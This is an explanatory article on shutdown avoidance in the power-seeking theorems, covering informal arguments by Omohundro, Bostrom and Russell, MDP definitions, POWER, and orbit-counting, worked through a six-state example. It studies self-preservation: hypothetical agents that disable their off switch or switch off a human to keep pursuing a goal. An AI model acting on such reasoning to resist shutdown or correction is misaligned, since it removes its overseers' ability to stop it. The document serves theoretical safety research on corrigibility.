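# Shutdown avoidance in the power-seeking theorems

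## Shutdown as a state an agent cannot leave

Since at least 2008, researchers have argued that an AI agent pursuing almost any goal has a reason to stay switched on, because once it is off it can do nothing more for that goal. The power-seeking theorems are a mathematical version of this argument. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) proves them for Markov decision processes, the standard model of step-by-step decision making in reinforcement learning, which trains agents by reward. The paper models shutdown as a state the agent cannot leave, and concludes that for most ways of assigning reward to states, an agent that maximizes its long-run average reward avoids that state.

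### The informal argument

Omohundro's *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a lecture that the AI researcher Steve Omohundro gave in Memphis in March 2008, opens with a chess-playing robot that has not been given a goal of surviving. The robot can't play chess once it is off, so any action that lets someone switch it off scores very badly against its only goal. Omohundro therefore expected it to act strongly to prevent being switched off. He thought the same pressure would apply to neural nets, theorem provers and any other design that picks actions for their likely effect on a goal. *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (Omohundro, 2016) later reduced the argument to a single conditional about chess.

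Nick Bostrom gave the argument its general form in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). He calls an intermediate goal convergent if reaching it would help "for a wide range of final goals and a wide range of situations", and self-preservation comes first on his list. If an agent's final goal extends some way into the future, then in many scenarios the agent can make that goal more likely by acting later. It therefore has a reason to survive until then, even if it places no value on its own survival. Bostrom limits the claim for software agents that can copy themselves. Such an agent has less need to keep any particular machine running, and has reason to protect its goal instead.

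In Scientific American's *Should We Fear Supersmart Robots?*, the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell describes a robot whose sole instruction is to fetch coffee, which gives it a strong incentive to disable its own off switch. The philosopher Thornley (2024) quotes his later slogan, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead", in *The shutdown problem*. In a debate with the AI researcher Yann LeCun and others, partly reproduced in *Fetch The Coffee!*, Russell pointed out that this is easy to put into an MDP. The agent gets reward only for coffee, a human has some small probability of switching it off, and the agent can press a button that switches off the human. The best plan for getting coffee then includes pressing the button. This is, as he called it, "a simple mathematical observation", but it covers only one goal.

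The step from one goal to "almost any" is the weak point, because exceptions are easy to find. Russell himself describes an agent that aims to satisfy human values and knows that it is unsure what they are. This agent benefits from an off switch, since the human will use it to stop the agent from doing harm. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, argues that staying on may help an agent with one of its goals, but the agent may also care about human preferences or well-being, which can favor shutdown. He concludes that we can't tell whether an agent will resist shutdown until someone specifies its goals and how it weighs them. Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, tests Bostrom's thesis with decision theory, drawing an agent's basic desires at random. He finds biases, including one toward choices that leave less to chance and one toward preserving the agent's desires, but these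 are narrower than a general urge to stay on.

Turner's blog post *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*, a plain-language companion to the paper, illustrates the resulting stalemate with a skeptic who produces a reward function for which shutdown is the best outcome and concludes that the idea of a convergent goal is subjective. A theorem can break the stalemate by replacing "a wide range" with a comparison between the number of reward functions that favor avoiding shutdown in a given environment and the number that favor allowing it. Stating the theorem also requires specifying the environment, so readers can see which of its features the result depends on. This approach removes part of Thorstad's worry, since a reward function gives each state a single number that already reflects any weighing of goals against each other. Which numbers a real agent would have is still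 an open question that counting does not settle.

### States, policies and reward

An MDP has three parts. A state is a complete description of the situation at one moment; in Pac-Man, which Turner uses in his post, it is the game screen. An action is something the agent can do in a state. The transition function $T$ gives, for each state and action, the probability of each possible next state:

$$T:\mathcal S\times\mathcal A\to\Delta(\mathcal S),$$

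where $\mathcal S$ is the set of states, $\mathcal A$ the set of actions, and $\Delta(\mathcal S)$ the set of probability distributions over states. Both sets are finite. The next state depends only on the current state and action, and how the agent got there makes no difference. Everything else in the world, other agents included, goes into $T$: the ghosts in Pac-Man are part of the transition function, and so is Russell's human with a small probability of switching off the robot.

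A policy is a rule that picks an action in every state,

$$\pi:\mathcal S\to\mathcal A,$$

and a reward function attaches a number to every state,

$$R:\mathcal S\to\mathbb R,$$

which the agent collects at each step it spends there. Turner and colleagues define the environment first, without any reward, and then let $R$ vary while the environment stays fixed. This is what allows them to ask about many goals at once.

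Rewards arrive over time, so comparing policies requires some way to add them up. The usual way is to discount. Choose a discount rate $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 and multiply a reward that arrives $t$ steps from now by $\gamma^t$. With $\gamma=\tfrac12$, reward one step away counts half as much as reward now, and reward two steps away counts a quarter. The name is misleading, since a higher discount rate means more weight on the future. The value of a policy from state $s$ is the expected discounted total,

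$$V_R^{\pi}(s,\gamma)=\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\,\mathbb E\big[R(s_t)\big],\qquad s_0=s,$$

and a policy is optimal if no other policy has a higher value from any state. Every reward function has at least one optimal policy.

As $\gamma$ approaches 1 the total usually grows without limit, because the weights $1+\gamma+\gamma^2+\dots$ add up to $\frac{1}{1-\gamma}$. Multiplying by $1-\gamma$ turns the total back into a weighted average per step. The limit of that average is the average reward:

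$$\lim_{\gamma\to1}\,(1-\gamma)\,V_R^{\pi}(s,\gamma).$$

The effect of any finite stretch of rewards on the weighted average vanishes as $\gamma$ approaches 1. A policy that earns nothing for ten steps and then 1 per step forever has a weighted average of $\gamma^{10}$, which is about 0.35 at $\gamma=0.9$, about 0.90 at $\gamma=0.99$, and approaches 1 as $\gamma$ does. An agent that maximizes average reward would therefore accept any finite delay to reach a slightly higher long-run reward.

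### Why "off" is an absorbing state

Some states allow an agent to settle, and Turner and colleagues distinguish two ways in which this can happen. Write $\mathbf e_s$ for the distribution that puts probability 1 on state $s$. Then

$$s\text{ is a 1-cycle if }T(s,a)=\mathbf e_s\text{ for some action }a,$$

$$s\text{ is absorbing if }T(s,a)=\mathbf e_s\text{ for every action }a.$$

A 1-cycle is a state the agent can stay in forever. An absorbing state, which Turner and colleagues call a terminal state, is a 1-cycle the agent cannot leave. A robot standing in the middle of a room is in a 1-cycle that is not absorbing, because it can either stand still or walk away.

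The standard way to model shutdown in an MDP is as an absorbing state, written $\varnothing$. Every action in an absorbing state leads back to that same state, which fits shutdown because an agent that is off cannot do anything.

Modeling shutdown as an absorbing state also affects what the theorems can establish. Turner and colleagues prove that agents maximizing average reward tend not to end up in any one particular 1-cycle. For the robot in the room, this means it tends not to idle on that spot forever, though it may still cross it on its way somewhere else. An agent that enters the absorbing state $\varnothing$ can never leave, so a result that agents tend not to end up there is also a result that they tend to avoid shutdown.

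In this representation, the agent keeps collecting $R(\varnothing)$ at every step after it shuts down. This reward only measures how well a future with the agent off scores under the goal, and doesn't imply that the agent experiences anything. Like any other state's reward, it can be high or low. The shutdown state is the same however the agent reaches it. Shutdown is also permanent, so an agent that someone may later switch on again does not fit the definition.

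### A running example

An example with six states is enough to show all of this. The agent begins in a state where it is about to be shut down, and it can either allow the shutdown or avoid it.

| State | What the agent can do there | Where it leads |
|---|---|---|
| Start | Allow shutdown | Off state $\varnothing$ |
| Start | Avoid shutdown | Hub |
| Hub | Pick a room | Room A, B or C |
| Room A, B or C | Anything | The same room |
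| Off state $\varnothing$ | Anything | Off state $\varnothing$ |

All the transitions are certain. Turner's post uses a smaller version in which the agent either takes a candy and is stuck with it, or waits and then chooses between chocolate and a hug.

From the start there are four possible futures: off forever, or one of the three rooms forever after a step in the hub. Their discounted values follow from the formula above. Allowing shutdown gives

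$$R(\text{start})+\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}R(\varnothing),$$

and avoiding it and then choosing room $X$ gives

$$R(\text{start})+\gamma R(\text{hub})+\frac{\gamma^2}{1-\gamma}R(X).$$

Russell's coffee robot is the easy case. If the coffee is in room A, and the reward is 1 there and 0 everywhere else, then allowing shutdown is worth 0 and going to room A is worth $\frac{\gamma^2}{1-\gamma}$. The robot therefore avoids shutdown at every discount rate above 0.

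Two other reward functions are closer to each other, differing only in the rewards they give the off state and room B. Both give 0 to the start, the hub and room C, and 1 to room A.

| | $R(\varnothing)$ | $R(\text{B})$ | Value of allowing shutdown, $\gamma=0.9$ | Value of going to room B, $\gamma=0.9$ | Best choice at $\gamma=0.9$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First function | 3 | 2 | 27 | 16.2 | Allow |
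| Second function | 2 | 3 | 18 | 24.3 | Avoid |

Under the first function, shutdown is the best outcome. A goal such as using as little electricity as possible might rank outcomes this way. The function is valid, so it alone disproves any claim that every goal favors staying on.

Under the second function, whether the agent avoids shutdown depends on the discount rate. At $\gamma=\tfrac12$, allowing shutdown is worth 2 and going to room B is worth only 1.5, because the agent must first spend a step in the hub, where it earns nothing. The two options tie at $\gamma=\tfrac23$, and above that the agent avoids shutdown. Under average reward, the step in the hub has no effect, so allowing shutdown is worth 2 and going to room B is worth 3. For any reward function in this example, allowing shutdown maximizes average reward exactly when $R(\varnothing)$ is at least as large as each of $R(\text{A})$,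 $R(\text{B})$ and $R(\text{C})$.

The rooms are absorbing states too, since the agent never leaves the one it picks. Once the agent has settled, nothing in the mathematics marks $\varnothing$ as being off. It differs from the rooms only in its position in the diagram, alone on one branch while the three rooms are on the other. If all one knows is that each state is one option among four, an agent maximizing average reward has as much reason to avoid room A as to avoid $\varnothing$. The theorems describe what an agent tends to lose by giving up several possible futures for one, and they apply to shutdown to the extent that shutdown involves such a loss of options.

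### The shutdown problem

Thornley defines the shutdown problem as designing agents that shut down when someone presses a shutdown button, do not try to cause or prevent the press, and otherwise pursue goals competently. Some agents meet the first two conditions trivially. Thornley's example is MuZero, DeepMind's game-playing system, which has no information about being switched off and no way to interfere. The problem becomes difficult when agents understand their situation and can act on that understanding.

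Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) had posed the problem more broadly in *Corrigibility*. They call an AI system corrigible if it cooperates with what its creators regard as a corrective intervention, including shutdown and changes to its preferences. They analyzed several utility functions (numerical scores for outcomes) meant to produce such behavior and could not show that any of them met all their requirements. Thorstad narrows the problem. He replaces the button with any request to shut down, limits the demand to specified circumstances, and drops the ban on causing shutdown, since he sees nothing wrong with an agent encouraging its own shutdown when its actions would lead to catastrophe.

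In the six-state example, Thornley's first condition holds automatically, because an agent in the off state stays there by definition. Before shutdown, however, both agents fail the condition on interference. The agent with the second reward function gets out of the way of the button. The agent with the first reward function allows shutdown, but only because it scores the off state above every other state, so it would have a reason to press the button itself if nobody else were about to. Neither reward function produces an agent that allows shutdown only when someone asks and otherwise goes to the best room.

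Two kinds of theorem are relevant to the problem. Turner and colleagues fix the environment and compare how many reward functions favor avoiding shutdown with how many favor allowing it. Soares and colleagues, like Thornley, start from axioms of rational preference, which are conditions on how an agent ranks its options, and derive what an agent that satisfies them has reason to do about the button. Thornley keeps the states and actions of an MDP but leaves out the reward function, because he is modelling an agent after training, with preferences over whole sequences of states and actions. In the example, Turner and colleagues consider every way of assigning rewards to the six states, while Thornley considers a single agent at the start that already prefers one branch to the other, whatever training gave it that preference.

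## Counting what an agent can still do

An agent in the hub can still end up in any of three rooms, while an agent that is off can only stay off. To use this difference in a proof, Turner and colleagues describe what an agent can still do as a list of possible futures, without mentioning reward. They then value that list across many reward functions at once with a number they call POWER, written in capitals to distinguish it from the everyday word.

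### Futures as counts of visits

Once an agent has fixed a policy, its future depends only on the environment. Turner and colleagues summarize that future by how often the agent visits each state, counting a visit $t$ steps from now as $\gamma^t$ of a visit. The resulting list of numbers, one per state, is a visit distribution:

$$\mathbf f^{\pi,s}(\gamma)=\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\,\mathbb E\big[\mathbf e_{s_t}\big],\qquad s_0=s.$$

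Here $\mathbf e_{s_t}$ has a 1 for the state the agent occupies at step $t$ and a 0 elsewhere, and the expectation averages over any randomness in the transitions. The agent is in exactly one state at each step, so the discounted visit counts always add up to $\frac{1}{1-\gamma}$. At $\gamma=0.9$ the total is 10 for every policy, and policies differ only in how they distribute it across states.

The set $\mathcal F(s)$ contains the visit distribution of every policy starting from state $s$. In the running example, these sets are small enough to write out.

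| State | Visit distributions in $\mathcal F(s)$ | How many |
|---|---|---|
| Off state $\varnothing$ | $\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\mathbf e_\varnothing$ | 1 |
| Room A (B and C are alike) | $\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\mathbf e_A$ | 1 |
| Hub | $\mathbf e_{\text{hub}}+\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\mathbf e_X$, for $X$ = A, B or C | 3 |
| Start | $\mathbf e_{\text{start}}+\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\mathbf e_\varnothing$, and $\mathbf e_{\text{start}}+\gamma\mathbf e_{\text{hub}}+\frac{\gamma^2}{1-\gamma}\mathbf e_X$, for $X$ = A, B or C | 4 |

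The off state has exactly one possible future, because every action there leads back to it and so every policy produces the same visits. Counting policies would hide this. The example has six policies that differ in where they lead (two choices at the start times three in the hub), and an agent that is off can still follow any of them. From the start, the six policies give only four futures, since the three that allow shutdown differ only in what they do in the hub, which the agent then never reaches.

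A policy's value is the sum of its discounted visits to each state times that state's reward, $\mathbf f^{\pi,s}(\gamma)^\top\mathbf r$, where $\mathbf r$ lists the rewards. At $\gamma=0.9$, a policy that goes from the start to room B and stays there makes 1 discounted visit to the start, 0.9 to the hub and 8.1 to the room. If the reward is 2 in room B and 0 on the way, the value is 16.2, as found earlier by summing over time. The optimal value, $V_R^*(s,\gamma)$, is the largest such product over the visit distributions in $\mathcal F(s)$.

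Everything the environment contributes is now in $\mathcal F(s)$, and everything the goal contributes is in $\mathbf r$.

### Futures that no goal needs

Some futures can be left off the list. All those in the table have to stay, because a reward of 1 in the state where the agent settles, and 0 everywhere else, makes that future the unique best one. But suppose there were a door between rooms A and B, so that an agent in either room could stay or walk through. From room A it would have three futures, with these visits at $\gamma=0.9$:

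| Policy | Visits to A | Visits to B |
|---|---|---|
| Stay in A | 10 | 0 |
| Walk to B and stay | 1 | 9 |
| Walk back and forth forever | 5.26 | 4.74 |

The bottom row is a weighted average of the rows above it, with weight $\frac{\gamma}{1+\gamma}\approx0.47$ on staying in A. An average of two numbers can't exceed the larger one, so no reward function makes walking back and forth strictly better than both alternatives. Turner and colleagues call such a visit distribution dominated. The non-dominated ones, $\mathcal F_{\text{nd}}(s)$, are strictly best for some reward function at some discount rate between 0 and 1.

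Leaving out dominated visit distributions never changes the optimal value. Suppose several visit distributions tie for best under some reward function, and every reward then changes by a tiny random amount. Because there are only finitely many visit distributions, the suboptimal ones trail by at least some fixed margin, so a small enough change won't let any of them catch up. But the change will almost certainly break the tie, because two different visit distributions have equal value only on a measure-zero set of reward functions. The one that comes out ahead is strictly best for the changed rewards, so it is non-dominated, and it was already among the best for the original rewards.

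Turner and colleagues show that if a future is strictly best for some reward function at one discount rate, then for any other rate between 0 and 1, one can build a reward function that makes it strictly best at that rate. Which futures are worth keeping therefore depends only on the environment, not on the discount rate.

### Shares of time in the long run

The factor $1-\gamma$ that turned total reward into average reward also turns visits into shares of time. The limit of those shares as $\gamma$ approaches 1 is a recurrent state distribution, or RSD:

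$$\text{RSD}(s)=\Big\{\lim_{\gamma\to1}(1-\gamma)\,\mathbf f^{\pi,s}(\gamma)\ :\ \pi\in\Pi\Big\},$$

where $\Pi$ is the set of all policies. The average reward of a policy is its RSD multiplied by the rewards. In the running example,

$$\text{RSD}(\text{start})=\{\mathbf e_\varnothing,\mathbf e_A,\mathbf e_B,\mathbf e_C\},\quad \text{RSD}(\text{hub})=\{\mathbf e_A,\mathbf e_B,\mathbf e_C\},\quad \text{RSD}(\varnothing)=\{\mathbf e_\varnothing\}.$$

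The start and the hub have dropped out because the agent spends only one step in each, a share of its time that shrinks to zero in the long run. With the door in place, walking back and forth would give $\tfrac12(\mathbf e_A+\mathbf e_B)$, which no reward function makes strictly best. A 1-cycle that the agent can be sure of reaching always gives a non-dominated RSD, because a reward for that state alone makes staying there better than any RSD that puts weight on other states.

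### From futures to POWER

Turner and colleagues take their idea of power from a view in philosophy, the dispositional view, on which power is the ability to achieve a range of goals. In an interview on the AI safety podcast AXRP, Turner added that the French *pouvoir* is both the verb "to be able" and the noun "power". In an MDP a goal is a reward function, and the optimal value measures how well an agent can achieve it from where it is. So a natural first attempt is to average the optimal value over a distribution $\mathcal D$ of reward functions:

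$$V^*_{\mathcal D}(s,\gamma)=\mathbb E_{\mathbf r\sim\mathcal D}\Big[\max_{\mathbf f\in\mathcal F(s)}\mathbf f(\gamma)^\top\mathbf r\Big].$$

The rewards have to be bounded so that the average exists. The maximum is inside the average, so the agent picks the best future for each reward function. If it had to pick before knowing the reward function, three rooms with the same expected reward would be worth no more than one.

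For concrete numbers, let each state's reward be an independent random draw between 0 and 1, with all values equally likely. The chance that $n$ such draws all fall below $x$ is $x^n$, so the largest of them is on average

$$\int_0^1(1-x^n)\,dx=\frac{n}{n+1},$$

which is $\tfrac12$ for one draw, $\tfrac23$ for two and $\tfrac34$ for three. An agent that is off gets one draw forever. An agent in the hub gets one draw for its current step and then the best of three.

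Average optimal value has two defects as a measure of power. It includes the reward for the state the agent is already in, which the agent can do nothing about, and it usually grows without limit as $\gamma$ approaches 1. Turner and colleagues remove the current reward by subtracting $R(s)$. What remains is a sum over future steps with weights $\gamma+\gamma^2+\dots=\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}$, and multiplying by $\frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}$ turns the sum into a weighted average:

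$$\text{POWER}_{\mathcal D}(s,\gamma)=\frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\;\mathbb E_{R\sim\mathcal D}\big[V_R^*(s,\gamma)-R(s)\big].$$

| | Off state | Hub | At $\gamma=0.9$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average optimal value | $\frac12\cdot\frac{1}{1-\gamma}$ | $\frac12+\frac34\cdot\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}$ | 5 and 7.25 |
| Current reward subtracted | $\frac12\cdot\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}$ | $\frac34\cdot\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}$ | 4.5 and 6.75 |
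| Multiplied by $\frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}$ | $\frac12$ | $\frac34$ | 0.5 and 0.75 |

POWER is $\tfrac12$ for the off state and $\tfrac34$ for the hub at every $\gamma$, because the discount rate cancels. The formula divides by zero at $\gamma = 0$ and multiplies zero by infinity at $\gamma = 1$, so POWER is defined as the limit at those two values, and Turner and colleagues prove that it is continuous there.

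The paper's example also gives $\tfrac12$ for the off state, and $\tfrac23$ for a state with two 1-cycles to choose from, where the agent can stay where it is or move to a neighboring state and stay there. POWER depends on what the futures contain as well as on how many there are. Another state in the example also has two non-dominated futures but less POWER, because the agent can either stay put or alternate with a neighbor where it cannot stay. If the neighbor has the higher reward, the agent can collect it only every other step. POWER is then $\frac{1}{1+\gamma}\big(\tfrac23+\tfrac12\gamma\big)$, which falls from $\tfrac23$ at $\gamma=0$ to $\tfrac7{12}$ at $\gamma=1$.

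The off state has POWER $\tfrac12$ rather than zero, because POWER measures how well things can go by the agent's goal, and being off may score highly under a goal drawn at random. The rooms also have POWER $\tfrac12$, for the same reason. The start has the most futures, and its POWER rises from $\tfrac23$ for an agent that cares only about the next step to $\tfrac45$ at $\gamma=1$. An agent that heads for a room at $\gamma=0.9$ passes through states with POWER of about 0.78, 0.75 and 0.5, because it gives up its other options to use one.

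Reversible moves change POWER very little when the agent is farsighted. If two states can reach each other in one step with certainty, and rewards lie between 0 and 1, their POWER differs by at most $1-\gamma$. At $\gamma=0.9$ this bound is 0.1, well below the gap of 0.25 between the hub and the off state. A gap that large requires a move the agent can't be sure of undoing in one step, such as entering an absorbing state.

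An older measure, information-theoretic empowerment, comes closer to literal counting. In a deterministic environment, it is the logarithm of the number of distinct states the agent can observe after $n$ steps. In the running example, empowerment is 0 at the off state, about 1.58 bits at the hub, and, at the start, 1 bit for $n=1$ and 2 bits for $n\ge2$. Turner and colleagues object that someone has to choose $n$, and they give an environment where empowerment keeps changing with whether $n$ is odd or even. They also describe two environments with equal empowerment, although the agent can choose its intermediate and later states independently in only one of them. In his doctoral dissertation, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Turner claims only that POWER "seems better".

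### Comparing states under other distributions

The values $\tfrac12$ and $\tfrac34$ belong to one distribution of rewards. Proposition 6.6 of the paper compares states without fixing the distribution. Its condition involves a relabelling $\phi$ that swaps some states in pairs and leaves the others alone. If $\phi$ turns every non-dominated visit distribution of $s'$ into a visit distribution of $s$, then $\mathcal F(s)$ contains a copy of $\mathcal F_{\text{nd}}(s')$, and

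$$\text{POWER}_{\mathcal D}(s,\gamma)\ \ge_{\text{most}}\ \text{POWER}_{\mathcal D}(s',\gamma)\qquad\text{for all }\gamma\in[0,1].$$

"Most" means that, among all the distributions produced by reassigning rewards among the states, at least as many favor $s$ as favor $s'$. If $s$ has a non-dominated future outside the copy of the futures of $s'$, the reverse statement fails for every $\gamma$ strictly between 0 and 1.

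Turner gave an everyday example on the podcast AXRP. Before going shopping, you can call a friend and either ask for a lift or say you hate them. Everything you can still do after the insult has a counterpart after the request, and the request leaves you with more options.

In the version of the running example with a door, swapping $\varnothing$ and A turns the off state's only future, "off forever", into "in room A forever", which is one of the futures available from A. From A, the agent can also walk to B. So room A has more POWER than the off state for most distributions, and under uniform rewards the values are $\tfrac23$ and $\tfrac12$ respectively.

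Proposition 6.6 doesn't cover the hub, because "off forever" is a future in which the agent never leaves its current state, and an agent in the hub has no such future. A more general lemma in the paper's appendix compares futures after removing the visit to the current state, as POWER does. Dividing what remains by $\gamma$ leaves $\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\mathbf e_\varnothing$ for the off state and $\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\mathbf e_X$ for the hub, where X is room A, B or C. Swapping $\varnothing$ and A makes the off state's future exactly match one of the hub's, and the hub still has the futures ending in B and C. The hub therefore has more POWER than the off state for most distributions at every discount rate. At $\gamma=1$, the paper's Proposition 6.12, which compares RSDs instead of visit distributions, gives the same answer.

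The proof of these results rests on the swap. Suppose some distribution $\mathcal D$ gives $s'$ more POWER than $s$, and write $\phi\cdot\mathcal D$ for the distribution after the states have traded rewards according to $\phi$. Every future that $s'$ had under $\mathcal D$ has a twin at $s$ that earns the same rewards under $\phi\cdot\mathcal D$, so $s$ now has at least as much POWER as $s'$ had before. Swapping twice restores the original, so the same reasoning also works in the other direction, and together they give

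$$\text{POWER}_{\phi\cdot\mathcal D}(s')\le\text{POWER}_{\mathcal D}(s)<\text{POWER}_{\mathcal D}(s')\le\text{POWER}_{\phi\cdot\mathcal D}(s).$$

Each distribution that gives $s'$ more POWER is thus paired with one that gives $s$ more, and no two are paired with the same one. The argument also works when $\mathcal D$ puts all its probability on a single reward function. The reward function in the earlier example, which assigns 3 to the off state $\varnothing$, 2 to room B and 1 to room A, gives the off state POWER 3 and the hub POWER 2. Swapping the rewards of $\varnothing$ and A gives the off state POWER 1 and the hub POWER 3. A distribution that treats all states alike, such as the uniform one, doesn't change under any swap, so for it the claim about "most" distributions reduces to an ordinary inequality between the POWER of $s$ and that of $s'$.

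The copy has to be exact, which Turner called "a pretty delicate graphical requirement" on AXRP. If each room were a pair of states that the agent must alternate between, the hub's long-run options would have the form $\tfrac12(\mathbf e_{X_1}+\mathbf e_{X_2})$. No relabelling turns $\mathbf e_\varnothing$ into one of these, so neither proposition would apply. Yet under uniform rewards at $\gamma=1$, the hub's POWER, the expected best of three two-state averages, would be 0.675, which is still above $\tfrac12$. So an exact copy is sufficient but not necessary for the hub to have more POWER. Turner suspected in the interview that a tiny change to the transitions would weaken the conclusions only slightly, but he gave no proof.

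### Where POWER can mislead

The result for most distributions allows exceptions. One extreme exception puts all the probability on the reward function that gives 1 to the off state and 0 to everything else. The off state then has POWER 1, the highest value possible, as does the start, which is one step away from it. The hub and the rooms have POWER 0. An agent in the off state can never act again, but it has maximal POWER here because its only goal is to be off. Any claim that shutdown reduces an agent's POWER therefore depends on which goals one considers.

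The other difficulty is that an agent may have no reason to seek POWER even when it is available. Turner and colleagues say that one action seeks more POWER than another if it leads, on average, to states with more POWER. This definition does not guarantee that optimal agents choose such actions, and an appendix to the paper gives a counterexample. From a state $s_1$ the agent can move to $s_2$ or to $s_3$. All the long-run options of $s_3$ are also available from $s_2$, which has one more. With uniform rewards at $\gamma=1$, POWER is $\tfrac34$ at $s_2$ and $\tfrac23$ at $s_3$, so moving to $s_2$ seeks more POWER. But that move is optimal for only $\tfrac13$ of reward functions, and moving to $s_3$ is optimal for the remaining $\tfrac23$.

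On the AXRP podcast, Turner gave the example of a teleporter that can take you anywhere on Earth except one place. You could spend an extra step upgrading it to reach that place too. The upgrade would give you more control over the future, but for nearly every destination you would rather teleport right away.

The fractions in the appendix are consistent with this. The extra option at $s_2$ is the best of the three for a third of reward functions, and for the rest, going through $s_2$ is a detour. The detour is worse for the agent even at $\gamma=1$, because Turner and colleagues define optimality there as the limit of optimality as the discount rate approaches 1 from below, so rewards along the way still break ties. For those reward functions, an agent judged on average reward alone would be indifferent between the two moves.

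The two measures give different results because POWER is an average, so it depends on how much an option adds, while the probability of being optimal depends only on how often the option is best. The extra option raises the expected maximum by $\tfrac34-\tfrac23=\tfrac1{12}$. All of that gain comes from the third of reward functions that favor it, where it adds $\tfrac14$ on average. The gain raises POWER but does not make $s_2$ optimal for most reward functions.

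The counterexample works only if the two moves share long-run options. When they lead to separate sets of options, and one set contains a copy of the other, Turner and colleagues show that the move toward the larger set tends both to seek more POWER and to maximize average reward. The running example starts with such a choice, between $\{\mathbf e_\varnothing\}$ and $\{\mathbf e_A,\mathbf e_B,\mathbf e_C\}$. Corollary 6.14, from which they conclude that agents tend to avoid shutdown, compares these sets of long-run options directly, without using POWER.

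## What it means for most reward functions to favor an action

Even in the six-state example, infinitely many reward functions favor allowing shutdown and infinitely many favor avoiding it. Gallow proves that whenever two acts differ in their expected consequences, infinitely many possible sets of desires favor each act over the other. A claim about "most" reward functions therefore needs a way of counting them. Turner and colleagues sort reward functions into finite groups, called orbits, and compare how many in each group favor each action.

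### Rearranging the rewards

Two of the reward functions compared earlier differ only in a swap: trading the rewards of $\varnothing$ and room B turns either one into the other. The general operation is a permutation $\phi$, a rule that sends every state to a state and never sends two states to the same one. The permuted reward function $\phi\cdot R$ gives $\phi(s)$ the reward that $R$ gave $s$:

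$$(\phi\cdot R)(\phi(s))=R(s).$$

Rearranging the rewards assigns the same six numbers to different states. The environment doesn't change, so the agent can make exactly the same moves. The coffee robot gets 1 in room A and 0 elsewhere. Rearranging its rewards yields a robot that gets 1 only in room B, another that gets 1 only when it is off, another that gets 1 only in the hub, and so on.

The orbit of $R$ is the set of all its rearrangements. The running example has six states, which have $6!=720$ permutations, so an orbit has at most 720 members. It has exactly 720 when the six rewards all differ, and fewer when some are equal, because swapping equal rewards changes nothing. The orbit of the coffee robot's reward function has six members, and the orbit of a reward function that gives every state the same reward has one.

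Every reward function belongs to exactly one orbit. A statement that holds in every orbit therefore covers all reward functions, and there is no need to decide how to weight the orbits.

Turner and colleagues compare two actions within an orbit by counting the reward functions under which each action is strictly better, ignoring ties. Action $a$ beats or ties action $a'$ "for most" reward functions, which they write $\ge_{\text{most}}$, if $a$'s count is at least as high as that of $a'$ in every orbit.

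This is weaker than the everyday meaning of "most", since an even split is enough. If the running example had only room A, there would be four states and 24 rearrangements of four different rewards, of which 12 would favor the room and 12 the off state. Avoiding shutdown would then be at least as good for most reward functions, and so would allowing it. A lemma in the paper's appendix makes this precise by showing that, in every orbit, $a$ is at least as good as $a'$ for at least half the reward functions.

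Results of this kind also can't be combined to show that most reward functions satisfy several comparisons at once. With six different rewards, each of rooms A, B and C has a higher reward than the off state in 360 of the 720 rearrangements, but all three do in only 180. Turner and colleagues give the same warning about POWER, because the reward functions that satisfy one comparison may not satisfy the next.

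### Why not a single probability distribution

It would be simpler to choose one probability distribution over reward functions and calculate how likely the agent is to avoid shutdown, but the answer depends on the distribution. In the running example, independent uniform rewards give a probability of $\tfrac34$ under average reward, since each of the four places to end up is equally likely to have the highest reward. If the distribution instead puts all its probability on the reward function that gives 1 to the off state and 0 elsewhere, the agent avoids shutdown with probability 0. Turner and colleagues note that what optimal policies tend to do seems to depend on one's prior beliefs about the reward.

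Their solution is to prove the statement for every distribution, by permuting distributions as well as reward functions. The permuted distribution $\phi\cdot\mathcal D$ draws a reward function from $\mathcal D$ and then rearranges it with $\phi$. The orbit of $\mathcal D$ contains all the distributions this produces. If $f_1$ and $f_2$ are two quantities that depend on the distribution, such as the probability that each of two actions is optimal, then $f_1(\mathcal D)\ge_{\text{most}}f_2(\mathcal D)$ means that for every $\mathcal D$,

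$$\big|\{\mathcal D'\in\text{orbit}(\mathcal D):f_1(\mathcal D')>f_2(\mathcal D')\}\big|\ \ge\ \big|\{\mathcal D'\in\text{orbit}(\mathcal D):f_1(\mathcal D')<f_2(\mathcal D')\}\big|,$$

where the bars count the members of a set. A single reward function is the special case in which $\mathcal D$ puts all its probability on one point.

Suppose a designer believes that the off state's reward lies between 1 and 2, that every other state's reward lies between 0 and 1, and that all values in each range are equally likely. Under her distribution, the agent allows shutdown with certainty. The orbit of this distribution has six members, one for each state that could have the high range. If a room has it, the agent avoids shutdown with certainty. If the start or the hub has it, the high reward makes no difference in the long run, and the agent avoids shutdown with probability $\tfrac34$. The five members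 other than the designer's own distribution therefore favor avoiding shutdown.

The opposite case is a distribution that draws each state's reward independently from the same source. Its orbit has one member, so, as with POWER, the comparison over the orbit reduces to an ordinary inequality. Avoiding shutdown is at least as likely to be optimal as allowing it. If the source never produces ties, the probabilities are $\tfrac34$ and $\tfrac14$. Ties can make both actions optimal, so the probabilities can then sum to more than 1. For example, if a fair coin sets each state's reward to 0 or 1, avoiding shutdown is optimal with probability $\tfrac{15}{16}$ and allowing it with probability $\tfrac9{16}$.

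So the result for independent, identically distributed rewards follows from the general one. Outside that case, the conclusion is about a distribution's whole orbit and doesn't determine which action any particular member favors. The designer in the example could accept the theorem and still believe that her agent will allow shutdown.

### 540 to 180

Under average reward, the start and the hub don't matter in the long run, so the agent compares only the off state and the three rooms. With six different rewards, there are 15 ways to choose which four go to those states and 2 ways to place the other two. The four chosen rewards can be arranged in 24 ways, and the off state gets the largest in 6 of them. The off state is therefore the best place to end up in $15\times2\times6=180$ rearrangements, and a room is best in the other 540. These counts are the same for any six different rewards.

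When some rewards are equal, the totals change, and so can the proportions.

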